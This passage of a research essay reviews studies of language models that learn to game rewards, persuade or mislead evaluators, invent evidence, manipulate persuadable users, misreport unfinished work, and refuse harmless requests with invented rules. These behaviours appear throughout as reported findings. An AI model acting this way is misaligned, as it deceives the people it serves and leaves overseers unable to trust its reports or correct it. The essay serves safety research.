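Rad and colleagues make a similar case for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker, or verifier, decides whether an answer is correct. Let $a$ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and $b$ the share of correct ones that it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, a correct answer earns

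$$J = 1 - a - b$$

more than a wrong one on average. In their model, the answers eventually become fully accurate whenever $J$ is positive, and noise affects only how long this takes. At $J = 0$ the model stops improving, and below zero it gets worse. Their experiments with a small coding model showed the same change of direction at zero.

The same reasoning applies to outcome noise if we treat success as an imperfect test of whether the model worked. $J$ is then the amount by which working raises the chance of success, 0.70 in the predictable task and 0.10 in the noisy one. Both are positive, so a model choosing only between working and doing nothing would learn to work in both tasks.

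Several experiments have found that training tolerates considerable random error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on basic Python problems and reversed all the test results for a random share of the groups of answers. The model's final score was within 1 percentage point of training without errors when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and about 2 points lower at 30%. At 40% and above, it fell sharply. The 1- and 2-point differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the confidence interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Reversing a whole group is also a mild kind of error, because it keeps the group's answers in a consistent order, though a backwards one. Reversing the results for 10% of individual answers seemed to do more damage.

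In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a model still learned mathematics well when 60% of the answers in its key were randomly wrong. With 90% wrong, it did worse than a model trained on a single correct example. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) suggests that models tolerate such errors because a wrong answer in the key can mislead a model only if the model sometimes produces that answer. If it never does, all its attempts at the question are marked wrong and have no effect on training. Many of the random errors may therefore have kept the model from learning from those questions without teaching it anything false.

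Some of the apparent tolerance for noisy rewards may also come from what models already knew. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a Qwen model that gained 21 points on a mathematics benchmark when trained with completely random rewards and 29 points with correct ones. The model could often complete the benchmark's questions from their opening words, so it had probably seen them before. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. A Llama model collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although a Qwen model did well at 40%.

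Even where noise only slows learning, the delay matters if training is limited or the model is learning something else at the same time. If a model in the noisy task starts out working and persuading equally often, it will shift toward persuasion, and more training won't reverse this because persuasion has the higher average reward there. If work had the higher average reward, enough training would favour it, provided the model kept trying it.

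### Errors that do not average out

Persuasion usually exploits an evaluator's predictable errors. Averaging over many scores reduces the random errors, which makes a consistent bias easier to learn. Suppose a judge's scores have a random standard deviation of 0.5, and confident wording adds 0.05 to the average. After 100 answers with confident wording and 100 without, the benefit of confidence is smaller than its standard error. After 10,000 of each, it is about seven times as large.

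Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and predictable verifier errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a verifier they could make unreliable in specific ways. Randomly reversing rewards mostly delayed learning. In other runs, the verifier accepted every answer containing a particular word, even if the sum was wrong.

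When the verifier wrongly rewarded answers containing "Certainly", a model learned to begin its answers with that word. It still did the arithmetic, but its accuracy stopped improving at about 64%, compared with 86% under a correct verifier. When the rewarded word was "python", the model began writing code-like text with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Once nearly every answer contained the rewarded word, nearly every answer earned the same reward, so correct arithmetic no longer had an advantage. Predictable errors can therefore stop a model from learning to do the work, in addition to rewarding it for something else.

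The number of errors a verifier made at the start did not predict how much harm it did. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low with one that accepted errors on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer mistakes at first but did more harm, probably because its errors did not cancel out and pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

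In the tests with trigger phrases, it mattered more how often the model already used the phrase and whether answers containing it tended to be correct. Models tended to drop phrases that were rare and went with wrong answers. This is a reason to worry about persuasion in language models, which write fluent, confident prose even before this training begins. On a hard problem, their answers may always be convincing but correct only 2% of the time.

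Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion in their survey. Errors that a model can learn to trigger can stop its progress or make it collapse, while random errors mostly slow it down. In one case, a model trained against an LLM judge gave little more than the phrase "Thought Process:" in 94% of its answers. They also report that a model did not learn to exploit an error that occurred only half the time. An inconsistent evaluator is harder to persuade, much as noisy impressions reduce the return to persuasion in the two-signal model.

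Some predictable grading errors give a model nothing to exploit. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes training in which the answer key included the model's own most common wrong answers. Most models did almost as well as usual when 30% of the key was wrong, and some tolerated 70%, although others got worse at 50%. Such a key rewards a different mistake on each question, whereas confident wording can help on all of them.

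Errors that a model can't exploit may still harm its training. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models were trained to turn questions into database queries. Those trained on a dataset with real annotation mistakes were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on a corrected version. An algorithm designed to compensate for noise did not restore the lost accuracy.

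These experiments show that training can find and amplify an evaluator's weaknesses, but they don't show that outcome noise makes this more likely. Testing that would require adding noise to the reward for honest work while leaving the weakness unchanged. For example, Egashira and colleagues' verifier could give a reward of 1 to any answer containing "Certainly", and give other correct answers 1.25 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Honest arithmetic would still earn 1 on average, so if the model shifted to "Certainly" faster than it did without the noise, the noise would be the cause.

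## Language models trained on the approval of a persuadable evaluator

Human evaluators and LLM judges have weaknesses that nobody planned, unlike the verifier that researchers built to accept any answer containing "Certainly". Developers still rely on these evaluators' approval to train models for work that no automatic checker can grade, such as essays, advice and open-ended research.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings of a language model's answers. They then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

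### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF mathematically for an evaluator with a partial view. Someone who asks an AI agent to install software, for example, may see only a short log. Let $J$ be the true average value of the agent's behaviour and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average value the evaluator would infer from what they can see. Training on the evaluator's feedback favours the behaviour with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$.

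The evaluator overrates some results and underrates others. If $\bar{E}^+$ is the average amount of overrating and $\bar{E}^-$ the average amount of underrating, then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-.$$

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained behaviour with the best possible behaviour. Deceptive inflation raises both the behaviour's apparent value and how much the evaluator overrates it. Overjustification reduces how much the evaluator underrates the behaviour, but also lowers its true value. They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan the next steps, but spends the whole hour explaining, which leaves the adviser better informed but harms the project.

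They prove that if the same events always look the same to the evaluator, at least one of these failures must occur whenever training prefers an inferior behaviour to the best one. The inferior behaviour has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best one, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must then be larger too, which is possible only if $\bar{E}^+$ has risen or $\bar{E}^-$ has fallen.

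In one of their examples, an agent can install NumPy, a software package. A successful installation is worth 5, a failed one −1 and no attempt 0. The normal log records only errors, so a success looks the same as no attempt. A detailed log proves the success, but the user dislikes reading it, so a success is then worth only, say, 4. Suppose the installation works 90% of the time. The table shows how each choice looks to a wary user, who thinks an empty log means a 50% chance that the agent installed NumPy, and to a trusting user, who thinks it means a 90% chance.

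| Agent's choice | True value | Apparent value to wary user | Apparent value to trusting user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Install with normal log | 4.4 | 2.15 | 3.95 |
| Install with detailed log | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Neither user gets the best behaviour, because the wary user's feedback trains the agent to produce the detailed log (overjustification) and the trusting user's feedback trains it to skip the work (deceptive inflation).

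Outcome noise can turn the first failure into the second. Suppose a success is worth 8 but happens only 60% of the time, so installing with the normal log still has a true value of 4.4. But to the wary user, skipping now looks worth 4.0 and installing with the detailed log looks worth 3.8, so the agent learns to skip, which leaves no failures for the user to see.

This depends on the user's trust staying at 50% while the agent installs nothing. Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly, the apparent and true values would be equal. The evaluator in the two-signal model knew only how much persuasion to expect.

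Lang and colleagues also describe agents that hide bad luck, or give something up to reveal good luck, when they caused neither. Even when the evaluator's observations are noisy, a learning algorithm with a correct model of a rational evaluator can recover the true values from enough feedback, provided that different events still look different on average. Missing information can be harder to overcome. In another example, the agent can suppress error messages during an installation. A success then looks the same with or without the suppression, so the algorithm cannot learn from any amount of feedback how the user values each case.

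### Human evaluators with a few minutes to decide

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports experiments with real evaluators. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people online to judge these answers, allowing three minutes for each. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run it on their own test inputs. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

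During training, the researchers used automatic scores in place of these people's judgements. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on judgements of similar answers and another trained on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness.

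Training barely improved correctness in any of the three set-ups, but evaluators approved more of the answers and made more mistakes.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
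| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the student evaluators' accuracy fell below chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain the decline, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained models' arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Their incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came mainly from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The paper calls for tests of whether aids such as debates between models help people catch such subtle errors.

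These results allow a more realistic version of the three-task example. In the original, persuasion worked after 30% of failures and honest failures always earned nothing. The students approved 29.6% of wrong programs before the training and 47.9% after it. Suppose the evaluator approves 29.6% of failures from an agent that works and 47.9% of failures from an agent that persuades.

| Task | Working earns | Persuading earns |
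|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Noisy | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Difficult | 0.37 | 0.49 |

An 18-point improvement in persuasiveness is enough to make persuasion the better choice in the noisy task and the difficult task, but far from enough in the predictable task. The calculation assumes that evaluators approve every success and that persuasion works equally well in all three tasks.

### Users who differ in how easily they can be swayed

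Developers can also train models on the ratings users give, such as a thumbs up. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with language models playing the users. Over several rounds, the researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the conversations these users rated best and worst. The users wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky action or a view on a political question. Some highly rated harmful replies, such as encouragement to take drugs.

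Before training, the model behaved well except in some of its advice on risky actions. After a few rounds of training, it gave harmful replies in all four settings. In the booking setting, for example, it told users that it had made a reservation when the booking tool had returned an error. The model could not succeed honestly there, so this result is better evidence about the effects of difficulty than of noise.

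Few real users would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the emotional-support test with a group of users in which only 2% would. The model learned to give harmful replies to those users while treating the others properly. It could tell them apart because it had notes on each user's history, which might suggest, for instance, that the user was gullible.

A simple calculation shows why 2% is enough. Suppose a harmful reply raises a persuadable user's rating by 1 and lowers anyone else's by 1. Giving such replies to everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98, or −0.96. Giving them only to persuadable users raises the average by 0.02, with no offsetting loss.

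This shows a limit to the protection that noisy impressions offer in the two-signal model. Differences in how evaluators react aren't noise to an agent that can predict each evaluator's reaction. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are safer than users in this respect, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it.

Adding standard safety examples did little to prevent the harmful replies, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but in the booking setting it led to subtler manipulation. The trained model stopped inventing reservations and instead discouraged users from booking at all. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no increase after the harmful training, so a developer who relied on them could have missed the problem.

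### LLM judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a more careful evaluator would solve the problem by comparing LLM judges that gave a score immediately with judges that reasoned first. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold standard and scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges to imitate these scores. Each smaller judge then supplied the rewards for training other models, while the gold-standard judge separately scored those models' answers to new requests.

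When the training judge scored answers immediately, its scores rose, usually to the maximum of 9, but the gold-standard scores eventually fell. A larger judge only delayed the fall. When the training judge reasoned before scoring, the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for about 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rapidly.

One high-scoring model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had stopped doing the task, even though the scores made it look as if reasoning had solved the problem. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it refused harmless requests, such as one for a short essay on personal habits, and justified each refusal with an invented rule and praise for its own answer. It did this consistently across the 100 examples they inspected. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions to guard against the trick did not help.

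The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. When GPT-4.1 compared answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark, this model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing section, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on harder general requests, but a second model, trained by a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on them, close to o3's score. The second model used a related trick, adding requirements that the user had never made and that its own answer met.

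A judge's agreement with the gold standard on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how well it worked in training. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement, and B stands for billions of parameters, a measure of a model's size.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold standard | Final gold-standard score of trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate score, 14B | 87.8 | Low |
| Immediate score with written criteria, 14B | 89.7 | Low |
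| Reasoning, 8B, trained only on gold-standard scores | 86.0 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4B, also trained on gold-standard reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B, also trained on gold-standard reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The judges that learned from the gold standard's reasoning probably acquired its weaknesses, so the gold standard overrated the same answers they did. The other judges had different weaknesses, and the gold standard could detect when a model was exploiting those. A developer who checks a model with a close relative of its training judge may therefore see steady progress even when an unrelated judge would detect the exploitation.

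### Rewarding a model for changing beliefs

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the goal is to change the evaluator's mind. They built a game from the records of criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One model plays the prosecutor and has three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model, that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor receives a list of evidence and an instruction to be honest about it. Its reward is the increase in the juror's belief in conviction, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The prosecutor's legitimate task is to present the evidence well, so inventing evidence counts as manipulation.

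The researchers trained language models of two sizes to act as prosecutors, using 1,121 cases, and tested them on 100 others. Against a stubborn juror, who began with a belief of 0.1, training increased the smaller model's average gain from 0.49 to 0.86 and the larger one's from 0.37 to 0.86. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The models also distorted genuine evidence more often and told the juror what to believe. They also invented more claims in two games they had not trained on, in which they played a house seller and a nutritionist.

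After training, the smaller model used false information in nearly every game against the stubborn juror, but in only 73% of games against a neutral juror, who began at 0.5. These rates probably understate the difference, because a game with one invented claim counts the same as a game with six. If such claims occurred independently, a rate of 73% would correspond to an average of about 1.3 per game, and an average of six per game would give a rate of 99.8%.

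The stubborn juror makes it possible to test what happens to fabrication when honest argument earns less reward. The researchers told the juror to update its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining an earlier belief with new evidence, so an ideal juror's response is easy to calculate. Suppose the genuine evidence is three times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if they are innocent, and invented claims that the juror believes double this ratio to six.

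| Juror | Starting belief | Gain from genuine evidence | Further gain from invented claims | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Stubborn | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

Honest argument earns less against the stubborn juror here, but fabrication also earns more, because there is more doubt left to remove. If genuine evidence gave a ratio of nine, honest argument would earn 0.40 against either juror, while doubling the ratio through fabrication would add 0.05 against the neutral juror and 0.17 against the stubborn one. The comparison therefore supports the idea that models fabricate more when fabrication earns more relative to honest argument, but it can't isolate the effect of a lower return to honesty. The final rates also don't show how much of the gap came from training, since the untrained model may already have treated the two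 jurors differently.

Across 8,800 games against the stubborn juror, logical argument was associated with larger changes in belief, but so were false information and distortion. The reward did not favor honest tactics over dishonest ones.

Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their invented claims were true, the models sometimes answered yes, and more often after training. They were also worse at spotting the inventions when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked separately. Teaching the models to recognise invented claims made them almost perfectly accurate, but they still used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before.

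Changing the reward worked better. Penalizing each such tactic cut their number by more than half, though it reduced pressure on the juror more than false or distorted evidence. The penalty also made the models less persuasive. Their average gain in the juror's belief rose by about 25% during training, compared with 76% and 132% for the two models without the penalty.

### Work that looks better than it is

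The models in these training experiments were small, but an April 2026 Redwood Research post discusses work by much larger models that improves faster in appearance than in substance. In one example, a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, and the model played down how much was missing in its report.

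Asking a second AI to review the work helped, but reviewers sometimes believed misleading reports, even when the researcher had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating. Attempts that cheated often achieved less but looked better, so the reviewers' assessments could be a poor guide to real progress. The post attributes the problem mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check work during training.

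One reply to Redwood Research's post gives the reasoning behind this explanation. Training can favour real success over apparent success only if the grader can tell them apart. When it can't, both earn the same reward, and apparent success usually takes less effort. Lang and colleagues' analysis makes the same argument, which holds even when luck doesn't affect the outcome.

An employee of an AI company replied that the post had convinced them the problems were more common than they had thought, but described the problems as simple learned habits, easier to detect than strategic deception. When asked directly, the models usually admitted leaving work unfinished. Another reader reported that Claude Opus 4.7, released a few days after the post, was better at finishing tasks. The post gave a 70% chance that the problems would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, but predicted that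 similar ones would persist on tasks where even experts disagree about quality. Wei and colleagues cite a July 2026 test in which a later model, Claude Opus 5, still used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers.

A model can also do poor work and report it confidently because it lacks the ability to do better. In another reply, Dai distinguished models that don't try hard from models that try but make innocent mistakes, and suggested the mistakes may be the more serious problem because they are harder to notice. A reader on Redwood Research's site asked how anyone could tell the two apart. Asking a model about its claims separately, as Wei and colleagues did, gives some evidence. But a convincing false claim earns the same reward whether or not the model can recognise it as false, so training can reinforce both kinds of error.

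These studies varied how well the evaluator could check the work or how easily it could be swayed, but none varied outcome noise. A program passes or fails the same tests every time, and the evidence in an Old Bailey case doesn't change between attempts. Poor checking can act like outcome noise if the evaluator's mistakes are random, but these models mostly exploited consistent mistakes.

When an evaluator consistently makes mistakes of this kind, persuasion has a large effect on its impression and real work has a small one. In the two-signal model, the relative return to persuasion rises fastest with outcome noise under these conditions. If the model is right, noisier outcomes would do the most harm with evaluators like the ones in these experiments.

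## Experiments that lower the odds of honest success

Several experiments from 2026 test the incentive more directly. Researchers give a model a task that contains a shortcut, make honest success harder while leaving the shortcut in place, and count how often the model takes it. This is like moving from the predictable task in the opening example to the difficult one. The argument about noise depends on models turning to shortcuts when honest work is less likely to succeed. These experiments can show whether models do this, but not whether luck has the same effect as difficulty.

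### When an honest answer loses the sale

The largest of these experiments, a June 2026 study by Zaman and colleagues, used 13,590 scenarios, six models and six environments. The researchers varied the instructions (from requiring honesty to permitting manipulation), the incentive to win and task difficulty.

In three of the environments, a model could manipulate by making claims about facts. It sold a product, argued the false side of a debate, or rated candidates for a committee while secretly attached to one. Across these three, difficulty had a larger effect than instructions or incentives in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and environment. In the other three environments, a model could manipulate through an action or a commitment, such as contributing too little to a common fund, and difficulty never had the largest effect.

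"Difficulty" means roughly how far an agent falls short of winning if it is honest. In the sales task, difficulty rose with the product's defects. A buyer asked five fixed questions, and a program checked the answers against the product's true specification. The share of misleading or false answers had an average slope of 0.087 for difficulty, compared with 0.026 for instructions and 0.010 for incentives. GPT-5.5 was the model least sensitive to difficulty, with a slope of 0.021, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's slope was 0.115.

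A defective product makes an honest seller less likely to make the sale, but it also gives the seller more to hide. A model that lied about half of all defects would give more false answers about a bad product than about a good one, even if its chances of a sale had no effect on its answers. Part of the slope may therefore come from the larger number of defects to lie about rather than from a stronger incentive to lie.

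The figure of 17 out of 18 also compares only the sizes of the effects and ignores their direction. The debate task measured how far the jurors' beliefs moved. Because the model had to argue the false side at every level of difficulty, this measures how well persuasion worked but not whether the model chose it.

It is also uncertain whether difficulty matters more for factual claims than for actions. When Zaman and colleagues allowed for having only six environments, the difference between the two kinds of environment had a p-value of 0.106. They write that the difference "survives" this test, but a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two kinds didn't differ. Much of the gap also comes from the committee task, where the difficulty slope was 0.603.

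Models can respond to rewards, even though incentives had only a weak effect in the sales task. There, the researchers only told the seller that it would earn points for a sale. In a bargaining task, they built a penalty for misstating one's valuation into the payoff. When the penalty was large enough to make lying clearly unprofitable, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying, while Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. The bargaining result is better evidence for the argument about noise, which also works through payoffs, but the researchers changed the return to lying, not to honest work.

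### Harder tasks with the same shortcuts

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text-based games and used software to record each use. Their difficulty experiment used five levels each of Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-Puzzle. At the harder levels, Wordle allowed fewer guesses, the tower had more disks and the puzzle started more thoroughly shuffled. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 played each version ten times.

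Most models used the shortcuts more often as the games got harder. Individual rates are imprecise (a rate of 50% over ten runs has a standard error of 16 percentage points), so the consistency of the pattern matters more than any one comparison. In a broader test by the same researchers, 12 models used a shortcut in 17.2% of runs on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

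Luck has little to do with most of this difficulty. Tower of Hanoi involves no chance, but three disks take at least 7 moves and seven disks take at least 127. The hardest Wordle level allows two guesses. The first guess can produce at most 3⁵, or 243, colour patterns, and the player can try only one word for each pattern. With 2,000 possible words, even a perfect player would win at most about 12% of the time. Luck probably matters most at the middle levels, where a good player wins some games and loses others, so a rate that keeps rising to the hardest level looks more like a response to difficulty than to noise.

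Roth and colleagues also counted a shortcut whenever a model opened a file containing the answer, whatever its reason. A stuck model may look around more and find the file by accident. But in some of their written reasoning, the models notice a flaw in a game and decide to exploit it. In a separate experiment with ten Wordle games in a row, a model that had used the shortcut once almost always used it again. So if an unlucky loss prompts the first use, the model could keep using the shortcut even after its luck improves.

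*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used longer tasks closer to office work, such as cleaning data, tracing faults through logs and speeding up programs. Each task had a standard version and a hard version, and both offered the same shortcuts. The hard version had more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and additional checks. A typical honest solution took 12 tool calls, such as running a command or reading a file, in the standard version and 23 in the hard version.

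| Model | Shortcut rate, standard | Shortcut rate, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Average of all 13 models | 4.6% | 9.2% |

All 13 models, from 2024 and 2025, took shortcuts more often in the hard version. The small increases from zero are not statistically significant individually, but the overall increase is. The average shortcut rate and the number of steps in an honest solution both roughly doubled.

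Thaman also joined tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Shortcuts became much more common in five-step chains, the shortest to include a step that models couldn't check themselves because the grader used hidden data. Thaman attributes the increase to that step. If that is right, this result is closer to the effect of outcome noise than the comparison of standard and hard tasks is, because a model that can't check its work is less sure that more work will be rewarded. But the evidence is thin, because each model attempted only five chains of each length. The average rate of 8.1% for five-step chains represents only about five chains with shortcuts across all models.

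Both studies also changed the other half of the relative return, making shortcuts less rewarding or harder to use. Models in Roth and colleagues' Wordle experiment took the shortcut less often when it was harder to find. In Thaman's tasks, stricter checks and tighter access cut the average shortcut rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate stayed at about 83%. So models seem to respond to the drawbacks of both options. Dramatic language about the stakes had little effect. When Roth and colleagues told models that they would be replaced if they lost, Claude and Gemini used shortcuts slightly less.

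### Tasks whose results vary between attempts

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) comes closest to studying unpredictable outcomes, although Gui describes the tasks as difficult rather than unpredictable. Gui gave models three attempts at each of 20 tasks from three large software projects, Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. The environment did not contain the official solutions, so Gui counted how often models searched for them. Nearly all of the eight models in the main comparison searched on some tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, tested separately as a baseline, made only one kind of search that counted, on a task where Gui considers it ordinary engineering.

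Gui chose tasks on which a model's reward varied between attempts, then treated greater variation as a sign of greater difficulty. More models tended to search on tasks with more variable rewards. Seven of the eight models searched on a compiler task whose reward had a standard deviation of 1.025, two on a text-editor task (0.698), and none on a task to correct an email address (0.642).

Variation is arguably a better measure of noise than of difficulty. If a model can only pass or fail a task, and passes with probability $p$, the variance of the result is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the model passes half the time but 0.09 when it passes 90% or 10% of the time, so a very hard task can have the same low variance as a very easy one.

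Even so, the pattern doesn't show that noise caused the searches. A model's results may vary because it tries different approaches, in which case they depend on its work and not on luck. The tasks also differ in other ways. No model searched on the two that asked for a fix to a copyright header and a small addition to a file format's description, and such simple edits give a model little reason to look for help. Gui did not calculate a correlation, and 20 tasks selected for their high variation would give only a rough estimate of one.

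### How models respond to repeated failure

Gui observed that models usually started with an honest attempt and began searching when it stalled. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for a signal inside models that might explain this. They had three models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. The researchers used the difference between the models' average internal activations for the two kinds of story as a "going badly" signal.

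The researchers then tracked the signal while the models worked on coding tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. In Qwen3.6-27B, the signal rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' overall size over the ten turns before a cheat, and it barely changed in runs without cheating. When a cheating run and an honest run were picked at random, the rise was larger in the cheating run 77% of the time. The signal's level predicted cheating poorly, because 73% of the honest runs also reached the level at which other runs cheated.

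To test whether the signal affects behaviour, the researchers added it to Qwen's activations or subtracted it. Subtracting it cut cheating from 97% to 39% on one task, while subtracting a random signal made no difference. Adding it raised cheating from 41% to 87% on another task. These changes to the signal were about ten times as large as its natural rise, so it probably explains only part of ordinary cheating. Doubling the subtraction that had produced the 39% rate cut cheating to zero, but largely because the model began to report failed tests as passed.

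The results were less clear in the other models. In Gemma-4-31B, the signal rose before cheating on the impossible coding tasks, but changing it had no effect on a second kind of task, where the instructions left it unclear whether the shortcut was allowed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was high in failing runs whether or not the model went on to cheat. Subtracting it still reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it didn't increase cheating.

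This suggests a second way for noise to encourage shortcuts. In all three models, the signal grew with the number of failures reported to the model, levelling off after about ten. Bad luck can produce a run of failures even when the work is good. Such a model would respond to how often it fails, not to how much its work changes the odds of success. The two explanations make different predictions when work greatly improves the odds but success is still uncommon.

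### Results that point the other way

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents took shortcuts least often on a task where honest work achieved nothing, the opposite of what we would expect if a low return to honest work encouraged shortcuts. They gave seven agents three kinds of prediction task, each with a shortcut that improved the score on a public test but not on hidden data. LLM judges classified 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on a task where the public test shared sources with the training data, 72.5% on one where it contained near-copies of training examples, and 16.3% on one where the answers were unpredictable coin flips.

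The judging rule makes this comparison difficult. In the coin-flip task, agents often used the test answers to choose between models, which their instructions prohibited. Under the judging rule, this counted as reward hacking only if it showed in the submitted solution, so a stricter rule would have given a higher rate. The two main judges also disagreed more on this task than on the others, putting the rate at 11.7% and 21.0%.

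The shortcuts also differed. Half of the runs used basic instructions that prohibited using the test answers but didn't mention shared sources or near-copies, either of which an agent could exploit through what looked like ordinary modelling. The rate on the coin-flip task may therefore be low because agents are more reluctant to break an explicit rule, or because some accept that there is nothing to find.

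Prasad and colleagues also varied the amount of data, which is the closest their study comes to varying noise. The rate of reward hacking was 70.7% with 100 rows, 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. They suggest that honest patterns are easier to find in larger datasets. In the two tasks with a real pattern, the smallest training set came from only 20 distinct sources, too few to estimate the effects of 50 features. More data therefore made honest success possible as well as more predictable. But the rate did not decline in the task with shared sources, where the shortcut stayed attractive at every size.

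In the coin-flip task, more data also reduced the reward for gaming the score. The smallest version had 20 test rows, so a useless model's accuracy would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. An agent that tried ten unrelated models and kept the best would score about 67% on average. With 20,000 test rows, the same strategy would score about 50.5%. Noise can reward agents for trying repeatedly and reporting the luckiest result, which is a different effect from making honest work less rewarding.

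In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) report another result in the opposite direction. They trained models on arithmetic puzzles where they could get a reward by changing the puzzle or the test, then gave the models ordinary programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of reward hacking was 38% on HumanEval, a set of short problems, but 14% on a harder set from LeetCode.

The fall is more striking because these are shares of the solutions that passed the tests the model could see. If 50 of every 100 solutions to the easier problems and 20 of every 100 to the harder ones passed honestly, the reported rates would imply about 31 successful cheats per 100 solutions on the easier problems and only 3 on the harder ones. But the two sets had different problems and tests, so successful cheating may have been harder on LeetCode. The measure also leaves out failed attempts to cheat. While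 preparing the training data, the same researchers saw o4-mini sometimes cheat when it couldn't find a correct solution, which fits the usual pattern.

### Gaming a score and persuading a judge

Most of these experiments used automatic scores or hidden answers, so there was nobody to persuade. Even in the sales task, the buyer followed a script and asked the same questions whatever the seller said. The results are evidence that models look for alternatives when honest work is unrewarding, but those alternatives rarely involved swaying an evaluator's judgement.

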